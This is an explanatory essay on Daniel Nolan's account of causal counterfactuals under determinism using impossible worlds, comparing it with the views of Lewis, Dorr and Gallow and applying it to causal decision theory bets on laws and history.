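# Daniel Nolan's "Causal Counterfactuals and Impossible Worlds" (2017)

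## The puzzle of ordinary counterfactuals under determinism

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would have happened if something had been the case, such as "if I had set off the fire alarm at eleven, the fire service would have been here by half past." The "if" part is the antecedent and the rest is the consequent. Philosophers have used counterfactuals to try to explain causation, knowledge, ability and rational choice (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Counterfactuals*, 2019), but they don't agree on what makes a counterfactual true.

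Daniel Nolan's *Causal Counterfactuals and Impossible Worlds* is a chapter (pages 14 to 32) of *Making a Difference*, a 2017 collection edited by Helen Beebee, Christopher Hitchcock and Huw Price. Nolan asks what else would have been different if some ordinary event had gone otherwise in a world where the past and the laws fix everything that happens. He answers that the past and the laws can both stay the same, because the scenarios that determine what would have been different may be impossible worlds, which are ways things could not be.

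### Closest worlds

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the usual account of counterfactuals around 1970. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A had been the case, B would have been the case" is true when B holds at all the closest worlds where A holds, and false otherwise. The closest worlds are those most similar to the actual world. To judge what would have happened if a glass had dropped, we consider worlds much like ours in which it drops, and ignore those in which a wizard has made it unbreakable.

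The rule predicts little until we specify which similarities count, and that varies with the conversation. It can be right to say that if Caesar had been in command in Korea, he would have used the atom bomb, or that he would have used catapults, but not both at once. Offhand impressions of similarity can also mislead us. Suppose Nixon had a button that would launch the missiles without fail, and never pressed it. If he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet of the worlds where he presses it, the one that seems to most people most like ours is one where the signal dies in the wire and no war follows. Kit Fine raised this difficulty against Lewis's early theory. Lewis replied in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) that we have to work out the relevant similarities from the counterfactuals we already accept.

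Nolan applies this method to a limited class of sentences, which he calls causal counterfactuals. Their antecedents concern a particular event or state, and their consequents concern what happens afterwards. He leaves out "backtracking" uses, where we consider how the causes of the event would have had to differ. In Lewis's example of the contrast, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But one could also backtrack and reason that Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help.

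Each causal counterfactual has an antecedent time, the period in which the imagined scenario starts to differ from what actually happened. This period includes a short run-up: if a driver had taken the previous exit, she would have changed lanes and signalled first, rather than swerving at the last second or teleporting. Nolan admits that he cannot say exactly how long the run-up should be. He asks what else has to differ from actuality for the antecedent to be true, and calls this the deviation problem.

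### Three demands on an answer

Nolan thinks a good answer should keep the actual laws of nature, keep the actual past, and still work if determinism is true. He argues for each of these requirements separately.

Nolan's evidence that we hold the laws fixed comes partly from how we reason. We think that the weight would have been here, so the scales would have moved, so the lever would have tripped, and at each step we rely on generalisations that actually hold. It also sounds wrong to say that if someone had eaten at a different café, the laws of nature would have been different. Lewis calls an event in another world a "miracle" if it breaks the laws of our world (on his view, no world breaks its own laws, since a law has no exceptions where it is a law). Given our laws, such miracles cannot happen. We ordinarily think that someone could have worn a different shirt, and it would be odd if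 that required something that cannot happen. Nolan adds that few people who regret an action under their control blame the laws of nature for it.

The argument about the past uses the example of someone who comes home from a bar, worries about her umbrella, and finds it in her bag. She says that if she had left it behind, "that would have been the third umbrella I'd have lost this month." If she has in fact lost two this month, her remark is true. But this requires that in all the closest worlds where she left the umbrella in the bar, she had also lost exactly two others earlier in the month.

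If we altered only the scene in the bar and let the actual laws settle the rest, nothing would guarantee that the earlier umbrella losses still happened. In a chaotic deterministic world, a tiny change at one time makes for large differences later and, given the laws, large differences earlier too. Nolan's illustration is an extra butterfly flapping its wings now, which together with the laws might entail tornadoes in earlier years that never actually occurred. The umbrella example is also a problem for a proposal, which Nolan finds in work by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, to consider scenarios with no past at all before the antecedent time, because such scenarios contain no earlier umbrellas to have lost.

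Determinism is the thesis that the laws plus the complete state of the world at one time fix everything else that happens. The demand about determinism still matters even though many people think our world is not deterministic. Nolan points out that we often treat whether determinism is true as irrelevant when we use counterfactuals. A person can grant that the past and the laws ruled out her leaving the umbrella behind, and still ask whether she would have got it back if she had. Educated Newtonians who believed in determinism also kept using counterfactuals. The issue is still current, since Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, note that two leading interpretations of quantum mechanics, the many-worlds view and Bohmian mechanics, are deterministic.

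### Why no possible world will do

Lewis calls a system of laws deterministic when any two worlds that obey it perfectly are either exactly alike throughout all of time or not exactly alike through any stretch of it. Let H be the complete history of the world up to the antecedent time, L the actual laws, and A the false claim that the umbrella stayed in the bar. The puzzle arises in four steps.

1. Given determinism, H and L together entail every truth about what happens, and so they entail not-A.
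2. A world that keeps the actual past and the actual laws makes H and L true.
3. Whatever follows from the truths of a possible world is also true there. So not-A is true at that world.
4. The world was supposed to be one where A is true, and no possible world makes both A and not-A true.

Nothing here depends on umbrellas. The steps go through for any false antecedent about an event that the laws govern.

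Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, presents the puzzle as a valid argument. Its premises are that some stretch of history would have been the same if you had blinked just now (Past), that the laws would have been the same (Laws), and that whatever necessarily follows from things that would have been true would also have been true (Closure). If determinism holds, it follows that every actual truth would still have been true if you had blinked, including the truth that you did not blink. Dorr calls this conclusion Triviality. One could accept it and say that determinism leaves our counterfactuals without content, but Dorr thinks this is implausible even for a deterministic set of dominoes. Given a full enough description of the set, we can easily say which dominoes would have made a bell ring if they had fallen.

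That leaves Past, Laws and Closure. Nolan's use of impossible worlds amounts to denying Closure, which Dorr thinks is worse than denying Past or Laws. Most of the literature rejects one of those two instead. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, says that standard theories face the same problem, since they must deny either that the laws would have been unbroken had you chosen differently or that the universe would have had the same initial conditions. Gallow then offers a different semantics on which both claims are true.

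The problem remains even if determinism is false, for two reasons. First, laws that leave some matters to chance can still, together with the past, rule out a particular antecedent. Nolan calls this near-determinism. Second, even if the laws permit almost anything, keeping the past fixed right up to the antecedent time may require a fantastically unlikely quantum event, such as massive spontaneous decay or a large object tunnelling from one place to another. Nolan calls such an event a semi-miracle when it plays the role that a miracle plays in Lewis's theory, though it breaks no law. Few people think that if they had left an umbrella in a bar, a freak quantum event would have occurred. But anyone who wants to exclude semi-miracles will often find that no possible world combines their absence with the same laws, the same past and the changed event. How much this matters depends on how bad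 one finds semi-miracles, and Nolan says only that to many they look a little less bad than real miracles.

### What the rivals give up

Lewis gives up the laws. In his treatment of the Nixon case, the closest world matches ours perfectly until shortly before the button is pressed. Then a tiny miracle takes place, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain, and from there on events follow the actual laws to the holocaust. To make this world come out closest, Lewis ranks the respects of similarity:

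1. avoid big, widespread violations of law;
2. maximise the region of space and time that matches ours perfectly;
3. avoid small, local violations;
4. give little or no weight to approximate similarity of particular fact.

A world where a second small miracle stops the signal gains only approximate similarity to ours, because fingerprints, memories and a warmed wire remain. Erasing every trace would take a very large miracle. Under determinism, a world with no miracle differs from ours at every earlier time, and Lewis saw no guarantee that the differences would shrink further back in time. He thought small differences would soon have grown into large ones. Counterfactuals would then backtrack without limit, and we would know far too little to tell which were true.

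In *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, Jonathan Bennett (1984) found no cogent reason in Lewis's 1973 book to allow miracles in the closest worlds, and was prepared to let those worlds differ from ours at all earlier times. By 2003 he held a more mixed view. As Nolan reports it, the closest worlds may diverge from ours through chance, a small miracle, or imperceptible differences stretching far into the past. Determinism rules out chance, so under it Bennett gives up our laws in some cases and our exact past in others.

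James Woodward uses causal models, which represent a situation with variables and equations relating them. He evaluates a counterfactual by intervening on the model, which means cutting the links that normally determine the antecedent variable, setting it to the chosen value, and recalculating whatever depends on it. Woodward compares these interventions to Lewis's small miracles, so Nolan counts them as breaches of law. Nolan also objects that the method covers too little, since it gives no way to evaluate counterfactuals whose consequents are about miracles or violations of law.

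Nolan treats Peter Menzies's account most sympathetically. On this account, context selects one or more causal models, and a counterfactual is true relative to them. The "laws" of such a model need not be the real laws of nature. A model may also leave room for interfering factors, so that the antecedent can come true without violating any laws. Nolan thinks a view of this kind could satisfy all his demands in most cases. It fails when the model is true of the world, deterministic, and complete enough to exclude interfering factors, in which case Menzies allows a miracle.

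Dorr gives the most thorough defence of the view that the past would have been different, and this version of it is much less drastic than Lewis feared. Dorr agrees that we rely on facts about history when we reason counterfactually, but holds that history need only have been approximately the same. On this view, if you had blinked, the world until shortly before the blink would have differed only in negligible, microscopic ways.

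Such law-abiding worlds should exist because our best deterministic theories have continuous dynamics. Let F(x, p) be the state that p evolves into after time x, and let d measure the distance between states. For any initial state p, any finite time t and any margin ε > 0, there is a range of initial states p′ around p such that d(F(x, p′), F(x, p)) < ε for every x from 0 to t. So a world that starts close enough to ours stays as close as we like for as long as we like, provided the past is finite. To show that some of these worlds go on to contain the blink, Dorr argues against Lewis from Lewis's own observation that small differences grow fast. Because they do, worlds that are almost indistinguishable until a given moment spread out widely just after it. Among the worlds that track ours until a roulette wheel is spun, there should be some where the ball lands on each number. Neurons behave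 similarly, so for each medically possible course that a given person's brain could take over the next few seconds, there should also be some worlds where it takes that course. Dorr supports this with a conjecture from statistical mechanics that, given a system's present large-scale state, its large-scale future is approximately independent of its large-scale past. The conjecture is unproved, but physicists have used it to derive very accurate equations.

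Some antecedents can't be made true by a microscopic adjustment. For example, the nearest big comet is too far away for such an adjustment to make it hit Washington by yesterday afternoon. Dorr suggests that in such a case we might hold fixed only the approximate history of the Earth, and allow a series of flukes that prevents astronomers from seeing the comet coming.

Dorr also argues that miracles are a more serious problem than Lewis realised. Frank, a philosopher of physics, has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. If the past is held exactly fixed, then had someone put a glass of water on his lectern, the law would have been false and his whole career devoted to a mistake, which is hard to accept. In a parallel case about the past, Lavinia has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with the laws, entail that there is no glass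 on this lectern. On Dorr's view, a glass of water there would have made her wrong, but this seems much less strange, given what she chose to stake her career on. Dorr attributes the difference to complexity. People can state and believe a simple law, but no one can do this with a physical description of the early universe detailed enough to settle where a glass stands. He then uses the same case to raise problems about regret and rational decision.

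The umbrella remark depends on two earlier losses but not on the exact position of every particle, so an approximate match with the actual past would preserve the count just as well. Nolan himself says that Bennett's version of this idea has comparatively minor drawbacks where the laws are "kind enough to permit it", and if Dorr is right about the physics, realistic deterministic laws usually are. Nolan can still appeal to the plain judgement that if she had left the umbrella behind, the earlier past would have been just as it was. That judgement counts for something, but it supports his demand for an exact match less strongly than the umbrella remark supports keeping the large-scale past.

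### How much varies with context

Holguín and Teitel think the dispute over miracles rests on a false presupposition. Both sides assume that either the laws or the past stay fixed across a wide range of contexts, but Holguín and Teitel argue that ordinary speakers don't consistently hold either fixed. In 1849 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light with a spinning toothed wheel. It can be true to say that if he had got the same results with a slightly faster wheel, light would have been slightly faster, which would mean wholesale changes to the laws. In his book *What If?*, Randall Munroe considers what would happen if someone pitched a baseball at 90 per cent of the speed of light. He supposes that the ball reaches that speed by magic, then applies normal physics and concludes that everything within about a mile would be flattened. Someone might also say that if she were to lift the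 Empire State Building, she would drop it somewhere she'd never have to see it. The natural reading ignores the fact that the building would collapse around her hands.

Defenders of either side can answer that these are not standard contexts. Holguín and Teitel reply that the contexts left after excluding backtracking, altered laws and "what if" questions don't deserve to be called standard, and that a principle about them is of little interest. They mention Nolan's attempt to keep both the laws and the past, but set it aside for lack of space.

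The objection harms Nolan less than it would a theorist who claims to cover every context. He accepts that the relevant similarities shift from one conversation to another, and he offers truth conditions only for some uses of counterfactuals, "perhaps many typical counterfactual utterances." The Fizeau example falls outside the causal counterfactuals he covers, since its consequent is about the laws and not about what happened next. The baseball and skyscraper examples are harder for him because they seem to fit his description of a causal counterfactual. Each concerns a particular event and what would follow it, and neither backtracks. The baseball is a minor problem, because the explosion follows from ordinary physics once the ball is moving. But the natural reading of the skyscraper example requires the laws to stay suspended after the lifting has begun, and Nolan would have to say that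 a speaker who talks this way is using the conditional for some other purpose.

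## Nolan's answer with impossible worlds, and what it costs

Nolan avoids the puzzle at its third step, because the truths of an impossible world need not include everything that follows from them. Such a world can therefore contain the actual past, the actual laws and an umbrella left in the bar.

### Worlds as sets of propositions

Nolan suggests modelling a world as the set of propositions that are true according to it. The set for a possible world is closed under logical consequence, meaning that it contains everything that follows from its members. Nolan does not require this of sets in general, so some of them describe ways things could not be. In *Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach* (1997), Nolan proposed as a working hypothesis that for every proposition that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true.

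Some philosophers use "impossible world" more narrowly. One definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* covers only worlds where some sentence and its negation both hold. The umbrella worlds need not meet that definition. Under determinism, the past, the laws and the abandoned umbrella can't all be real together, but a set of propositions can include all three without including the proposition that the umbrella was not abandoned. These worlds are still impossible in a fairly severe way. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) separates worlds that are consistent in classical logic, even if they violate metaphysical laws, from worlds that break classical logic. Nolan's worlds are in the second group if the past and the laws logically entail that the umbrella came home.

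What is true according to an impossible world can differ from what is true about it. One of Nolan's examples is a set containing the propositions that there is a round square cupola and that everything that exists is possible. The set represents an impossible object, but according to the set nothing impossible exists. Another set might contain the proposition that roses are red, its negation, and the proposition that there are no true contradictions. This set is contradictory, but it doesn't contain the proposition that there is a true contradiction.

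Nolan also needs some impossible worlds to be closer to ours than others. Stalnaker and Lewis made every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent automatically true, but Nolan thinks we distinguish between them. 27 × 4 is actually 108, and 131 is prime, but "if 27 × 4 were 131, then 131 would be composite" seems true. The most similar worlds where the product is 131 keep the rule that multiplying two whole numbers other than 0 and 1 gives a composite number. "If 27 × 4 were 131, it would be 1310" seems false, because a world where the product is also 1310 departs from actual mathematics for no reason. Nolan grants that the example may not convince everyone.

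### What the closest worlds are like

Suppose that someone in a world W considers a causal counterfactual with antecedent time t. Nolan looks for worlds, possible or impossible, that meet four conditions:

1. The laws of nature of W are true according to them.
2. A claim entirely about what happens before t is true according to them if and only if it is true according to W.
3. No proposition true according to them says that a violation of the laws occurs.
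4. What happens after t develops in the natural way from what happens at t and the laws.

The counterfactual is true if its consequent is true according to all the nearest such worlds where the antecedent is true. For indeterministic worlds, Nolan would consider also requiring that none of these worlds represent a semi-miracle as occurring.

In one of Nolan's cases, a strong man in a deterministic world stands still beside a thin glass vase, holding a hammer. What would have happened if he had swung the hammer at the vase? In the worlds that meet the conditions, his past is exactly as it actually was, and that past and the laws dictate that he stands still, but at t he swings anyway. From then on things go as the laws would lead us to expect, so the vase would have shattered. It is false that a violation of the laws would have occurred, because the set contains no proposition that one occurs.

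Lewis dismissed worlds of this kind in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). He wrote that if he had raised his hand, "there would still have been no true contradictions," so worlds where contradictory propositions are each true can't be the closest ones. But this follows only if such worlds also make it true that there are true contradictions, and impossible worlds need not. A set can contain the past, the laws and the raised hand, together with the proposition that there are no true contradictions, much like the set about roses. Lewis's sentence is then true, and it gives no reason to exclude the world. Nolan instead writes that "there still are no true contradictions" need not be true according to the nearest worlds, which, read literally, means rejecting Lewis's sentence. That seems an unnecessary concession, since the sentence is hard to deny and is consistent with the account.

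Nolan wants this to be more than a technical fix. When we ask what would have happened if the man had swung, we mostly ignore how the swing would have emerged from the earlier state of his brain, and thinking about that tends to start us backtracking. Nolan suggests that ignorance only partly explains this, and that the rules for using counterfactuals may also be insensitive to such detail. The rules require the same past, the same laws and the usual dependence of the future on the present. Each requirement can be satisfied on its own, and they conflict only at a point that matters little to the practice, so philosophers who insist on a fully possible scenario may be over-idealising.

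### A gap in the account

The umbrella sentence, "that would have been the third umbrella I'd have lost this month," can come out false if worlds are not closed under logical consequence. The matching past supplies the two earlier losses, and the antecedent supplies the loss in the bar. In a possible world, it would follow that she had lost three. But a set of propositions that is not closed under logical consequence can include each loss without including the proposition that there were three.

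Nolan can't simply close the sets, because in classical logic everything follows from an inconsistent set. He admits that he has not said which conjunctions of past and later facts hold in the closest worlds, only that there must be plenty of the usual ones. He thinks we can judge the approach without an exact list, and that one would be implausible anyway, since it is probably indeterminate which counterfactuals are true in some contexts. That is reasonable for borderline sentences, but the umbrella sentence, his main evidence for keeping the past fixed, is not borderline.

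How complete the worlds have to be matters a great deal here. In *Counterpossibles and Similarity* (2004), Vander Laan uses worlds that contain either each proposition or its negation, so anyone who adopted them would have to settle every conjunction. Nolan's worlds can leave some matters undecided.

Nolan gives part of an answer in his 1997 paper, where he discusses the inference from "if A, then B" and "if A, then C" to "if A, then D," where D follows from B and C together. He calls this Conjoining Consequents, and thinks it fails for some strange antecedents. Suppose the only two things that were the case were that a red rose existed and that a red apple existed. Then both would exist, but it would not be the case that some flower was the same colour as some fruit, because that would be a third thing that was the case. Nolan still expects most of the closest impossible worlds to behave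 well logically, with "the odd isolated glitch," so the inference is usually reasonable even though it isn't valid. In the umbrella case, we know the glitch is in the step from the exact past and the laws to what happens in the bar, and counting umbrellas doesn't depend on that step.

One could try to make this precise by first setting the laws aside. The actual past is consistent with the imagined events from t onwards, since a Lewisian world with a small miracle contains both. Nolan could let his worlds include what the two together entail about particular events, such as the number of lost umbrellas, and then add that the actual laws hold and nothing violates them. He would have to choose carefully which of these consequences to include, because a complete enough list of events already entails that the laws have an exception. On this version, he and Lewis would agree about nearly all the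 particular events but disagree about whether any of them broke a law.

### Four costs

Some philosophers who accept possible worlds, including Stalnaker, are unwilling to accept impossible ones. Nolan replies that there are good reasons to accept them apart from causal counterfactuals. Nolan argued in 1997 that they add little to what many theorists already believe in. Anyone who takes possible worlds to be sets of propositions is probably already committed to the inconsistent sets too, and anyone who treats possible worlds as a useful fiction can extend the fiction. This argument is less helpful to someone who, like Lewis, thinks other worlds are as concrete as ours, because a concrete impossible world would literally have contradictory features.

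Nolan gives more space to the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition, a principle he named in 1997, which says that any possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world is. He sees two attractions in it. If something could happen, it seems that its happening wouldn't involve anything impossible. The condition also lets theorists keep the standard semantics whenever the antecedent is possible, and use impossible worlds only when it isn't. Nolan's own proposal violates the condition, because it says the closest worlds where the man swings the hammer are impossible, even though he could have swung it.

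Nolan already had doubts about the condition when he introduced it, and his later chapter adds an everyday counterexample. Nolan and a boy called Oliver arrange balls into a square grid, tip them into a bag, and count them as they come out. Nolan uses the totals, such as 4, 9 and 49, to explain what a square number is. One day they count 63. Nolan says they must have miscounted, because if the bag had held 63 balls, 63 would have been a square number. The bag could have held 63 balls, but 63 could not have been square, so if the remark is true, some impossible worlds are closer in that context than any possible world where the bag holds 63 balls.

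The remark is not a causal counterfactual, though it does sound like a good thing to say. Its consequent is a mathematical claim and its point is to show that the count was wrong, so we can't infer from it whether the condition fails for sentences about hammers and vases. Nolan acknowledges the related problem that most counterexamples to the condition involve unusual cases or contexts, whereas under determinism his theory violates it for almost every false antecedent of a causal counterfactual.

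To make this easier to accept, Nolan suggests that people might reason by combining their beliefs about how things typically work, what happened earlier, and ordinary ways for the antecedent to come true, and then imagining how the situation develops. They have no a priori guarantee that these beliefs fit together. It makes sense to look first for a possible situation that satisfies them well enough. But if every candidate contains a miracle or the wrong past, he thinks an impossible situation that satisfies them all is not so unintuitive. An opponent could accept this description and still say that when our assumptions conflict, we should give one up, as we do with ordinary beliefs.

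Nolan assumes, as a concession to his opponents, that the laws of nature could have been different. If they could not, the breach would matter less, because Lewis's worlds with miracles would be impossible too and Lewis would lose his advantage on this point. Dorr would still have an advantage, since his worlds keep the laws and change the past.

One might object that, in the vase case, a world where the man swings although the past and the laws dictate that he stands still seems very unlike ours, and that a world with slightly different laws, or with a past that left him ready to swing, is more similar. Nolan replies that we can't rely on just any judgement of similarity. The relevant standard, he says, comes from his three demands, and there may be no possible world that meets all three. Lewis can't fairly object to this reply, since he made the same kind of reply about Nixon's button.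 But it does prevent us from using similarity as independent evidence for Nolan's theory.

Nolan also admits that a full account would have to explain what makes an impossible world similar to a possible one. This may be hard. Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno made one of the few detailed attempts, but Baras proves in *How Close Are Impossible Worlds?* (2019) that their account leads to a counterintuitive result. He also finds that a suggested revision has a surprising implication.

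The remaining problem is for theories that analyse causation in terms of counterfactuals. They would make what causes what depend on how things are in inconsistent worlds, which seems odd. Nolan points out that defenders of these theories already face the complaint that they make actual causes depend on other possible worlds, and can reuse their answers to it. For example, they can say that how close a world is to ours depends on what ours is like, so causation ultimately depends on actual facts. Or they can offer the analysis as an important equivalence in which neither side is more fundamental. Nolan himself thinks that counterfactual analyses of causation, laws, chance and dispositions are unlikely to succeed, and not only because of their technical problems, but he sees nothing in his proposal that would rule them out.

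Nolan isn't sure that the proposal is the best solution. If no ideal solution exists, he thinks it deserves consideration as a candidate for the best of the imperfect ones.

### Gallow's alternative

Gallow also keeps both the past and the laws, but uses only possible worlds. He denies that if two claims would each have been true had you chosen differently, everything that follows from them together would also have been true. So he too rejects Conjoining Consequents, and he needs a reason that doesn't rely on impossible worlds.

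His reason comes from causal models. For Gallow, a causal counterfactual is true if some correct model makes it true. Suppose you decline a bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. Let B be 1 if you bet and 0 if you don't, let H be 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let W be your winnings in dollars. One equation, W := B × H, relates them. To find out what would have happened if you had bet, we set B to 1 and keep H at 1, because betting doesn't influence the coin. W is then 1, so you would have won a dollar.

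In a correct model, the variables must be distinct, which means at least that every combination of their values is possible. The equation must continue to hold in possible worlds not too different from ours where the variables on its right-hand side take any of their values, and those variables must not influence one another. Gallow argues that a model with variables for your choice and for whether a miracle occurs can be correct, and in this model a different choice brings no miracle. Similarly, a model with variables for your choice and the initial conditions can be correct, and there a different choice leaves the initial conditions unchanged. But no correct model contains all three variables, because given determinism, the actual initial conditions and the absence of a miracle fix your choice, so some combinations of values are impossible. Gallow therefore has no verdict on whether, if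 you had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been the same *and* there would have been no miracle.

Gallow has separate grounds for requiring distinct variables. Suppose a die has landed on 5, and we put whether it landed high and whether it landed odd into the same model. We would then have to accept that if it hadn't landed high it would still have landed odd, or that if it hadn't landed odd it would still have landed high, and both seem false. But the number of umbrellas someone loses in a month is not distinct from the losses that make it up, since nobody can lose two early in the month and none in the month as a whole. So Gallow's semantics, as it stands, also does not determine whether the umbrella sentence is true.

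It is also not obvious why your choice doesn't influence whether a miracle occurs, since if Lewis is right about closeness, the nearby worlds where you choose differently all contain one. Gallow replies that we should also look at nearby worlds where you make your actual choice in a slightly different way. On Lewis's view these contain miracles too, while our world contains none, so your choice doesn't determine whether a miracle occurs. Gallow gives a historical example. Without the birth of Jesus there would have been no Defenestration of Prague, but his birth didn't guarantee it, because a small difference in how he was born could have changed everything that came later. We only see this by considering other ways the birth could have happened.

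Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023), summarises Gallow's theory and raises eleven objections, which Gallow answers in the comments. Schwarz doubts that closeness can be intuitive similarity, as Gallow describes it, because the actual world is surely more similar to itself than any world with a miracle is. He thinks closeness must measure something else, and that Gallow doesn't properly explain what.

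Another objection relies on the freedom to choose which variables a model includes. Suppose the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1. Given the actual initial conditions, if the number is 1, an atrocity happens and you decline to bet that it never did. If the number is 0, the atrocity never happens and you take the bet. Schwarz builds a model that includes the initial conditions and whether the laws have this general form, but leaves out the number. The model is correct by Gallow's published criteria, and it implies that if you had taken the bet, the atrocity would not have happened and you would have won. Gallow concedes that a simplification in his paper caused the problem. He would restore a requirement from his 2016 theory that the model must also be correct in worlds we reach by changing the variables on the right-hand side. Schwarz finds this strange, because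 a world with a miracle plausibly has a different causal structure from ours.

Schwarz also asks why we should have to stop at partial models. If one correct model covers your choice and the laws, and another covers your choice and the initial conditions, he would expect a larger correct model to cover all three. He makes a similar point about bets. On Gallow's view, you should accept a deal that pays if there is no miracle, and another that pays if the initial conditions were as you believe, but it is unclear whether you should accept a single deal that combines them. Gallow replies with the example of a coin that you toss by taking the bet. It can be rational to bet that it won't land heads, and rational to bet that it won't land tails, but not to bet that it will do neither. This doesn't quite meet the objection, because the bet on neither pays only if both conditions hold, while Schwarz's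 combined deal still pays something when only one does.

Gallow thinks a theory of models with overlapping variables would be worth developing. Schwarz replies that developing one successfully would undermine Gallow's position. If a single model included your choice, the laws and the initial conditions, changing the choice would give different initial conditions, a miracle, or a logically impossible combination of values. Dorr accepts different initial conditions, Lewis accepts the miracle, and Nolan accepts the impossible combination. Gallow wanted to avoid all three.

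## Bets on the laws and the past in causal decision theory

Nolan's evidence for keeping both the past and the laws comes mostly from which counterfactuals sound right. Decision theory provides another test, because people use counterfactuals to choose between actions, and a mistaken theory of counterfactuals can lead to bad choices.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells you to choose the act whose expected causal consequences are best. In the version Lewis published in 1981, you divide your credence (your degree of belief, from 0 to 1) among dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a full specification of how the things you care about depend causally on what you do now, so K and an act A together settle an outcome. The expected utility of A is

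U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × u(outcome of A given K),

where Cr is credence, u is value, and the sum runs over all the dependency hypotheses. Lewis's followers usually treat each hypothesis as a list of counterfactuals about what would happen if you performed each act.

The standard argument for CDT uses Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Whichever she did, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more, so CDT recommends taking both. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, weights each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act. That makes one box worth $990,000 and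 two boxes worth $11,000. Causal decision theorists reply that taking one box is good evidence that the million is there but does not cause it to be there.

### Betting on the laws

In 2013 Arif Ahmed argued that CDT gives bad advice about deterministic laws. Suppose a scientist has credence 0.99 in L, a deterministic system of laws. She must end a paper by either endorsing L or denying it, and she cares only whether what she writes is true (worth 1) or false (worth 0). Clearly she should endorse L.

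On Lewis's semantics, denying L is at least as good as endorsing it. Suppose L is true and she endorses it. L and the past determine that she does, so the nearest world where she denies L has the same past until a small miracle occurs. L is false in that world, and her denial is correct. If L is true and she denies it, the nearest world where she endorses it also contains a miracle, so L is false there and so is her endorsement.

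| What is actually the case | Value if she endorsed L | Value if she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | 1 | 1 |
| L is true and she denies it | 0 | 0 |
| L is false | 0 | 1 |

The last row assumes that if L is false, it would be false whatever she did. On that assumption, denying L has the higher expected utility by 0.01, which is her credence that L is false. Even without the assumption, there is no case where endorsing L would succeed and denying it would fail.

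Schwarz (2014), in *Decision-making under determinism*, imagines how someone who took this advice would explain herself to a colleague. She would say that she believes L, but that since she is denying it, L would have been false if she had endorsed it, so she had no way to tell the truth. This explanation is unlikely to satisfy her colleague.

### The repair with impossible worlds

Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the semantics and not CDT. Everyone agrees that the scientist has no influence over the laws, so the natural dependency hypotheses are simply L and not-L. Nolan's impossible worlds make these the right ones. If L is true, it is true in the nearest worlds where she endorses it and in the nearest worlds where she denies it, even though L and the past rule out one of those acts. So endorsing L would succeed exactly if L is true:

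- U(endorse) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
- U(deny) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

They see the case as a practical counterpart of Nolan's observation that it sounds wrong to say the laws would have been different if someone had acted differently.

Ahmed argued that any theory worth calling causal must recommend denying L. He relied on the dominance principle that you should choose A over B if every possible result of A is at least as good as every result of B that matches it in all particular facts outside your causal influence. Williamson and Sandgren reply that the principle no longer applies once we admit impossible worlds, because some worlds where the scientist denies L and is wrong have the same past and laws as worlds where she endorses L and is right.

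The repair needs a limit on how impossible the nearest worlds can be. Suppose the scientist will in fact endorse L. In some impossible worlds she both endorses L and doesn't, and these worlds match ours in an important respect. If they were the nearest worlds where she doesn't endorse L, she would still succeed in them by endorsing it, and denying L would again look no worse. Williamson and Sandgren exclude them with a condition they call Localised Impossibility. Under this condition, if the actual world is possible, then, other things being equal, a world is further from ours the more impossible facts or events it contains. Once a world contains an impossibility, avoiding further ones generally matters more to its closeness than matching particular facts. Without such a condition, we could also make any counterfactual true by adding its consequent to the worlds where its antecedent holds.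 Williamson and Sandgren don't defend a precise ranking of worlds, so their condition doesn't settle which combinations of past and later facts Nolan's worlds include.

They credit Schwarz with a similar proposal. His 2014 sketch starts from Leonard Savage's decision theory, which assigns an outcome to each pair of a state and an act. The state can be that L is true and that the early universe was in a condition that, given L, leads you to endorse L. We can pair this state with the act of denying L and call the outcome "speaks falsely," even though the state rules out that act.

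Schwarz was uneasy about this. If L would still be true and the early universe would have been the same had you denied L, then combining these facts with your denial gives a contradictory outcome, and it is unclear what value to give it. If we refuse to combine them, it is unclear how to calculate the value of the act. Williamson and Sandgren reply that we should value an impossible world by the outcomes that hold in it. This works for the scientist because she cares about only one thing, which the nearest worlds determine. It gives less guidance for someone who cares how the past, the laws and her choice fit together.

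### Two ways to avoid impossible worlds

Dorr's view also gives the right answer about L, because he lets the past vary and keeps the laws. But Williamson and Sandgren describe a parallel case, Betting on History. You are certain of determinism and almost certain of H, the proposition that the universe was once in a particular state. You must endorse or deny H. If H is true and you endorse it, then on Dorr's view, if you had denied it, the past would have been slightly different and H would have been false. The table for L also applies with H in place of L, so CDT permits you to deny something you are almost certain is true.

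Dorr can reply, as in the Lavinia case, that people rarely have beliefs about the early universe detailed enough for this to happen. Williamson and Sandgren answer that Newcomb's problem is far-fetched too, and that a correct decision theory never recommends something irrational. Schwarz had described a similar bet in 2014, in which God might have told you about the early universe. I think Williamson and Sandgren's answer shows that CDT can't use Dorr's counterfactuals without further changes, but it doesn't show that those counterfactuals are wrong in ordinary speech.

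Williamson and Sandgren also offer a repair that uses only possible worlds. They suggest that the scientist is really betting on whether L holds in the actual world. Here "the actual world" is a rigid designator, which means it refers to this world even when we talk about others. If she had denied L, a miracle would have occurred, but it would still have been true that this world obeys L. So the values are again 0.99 and 0.01.

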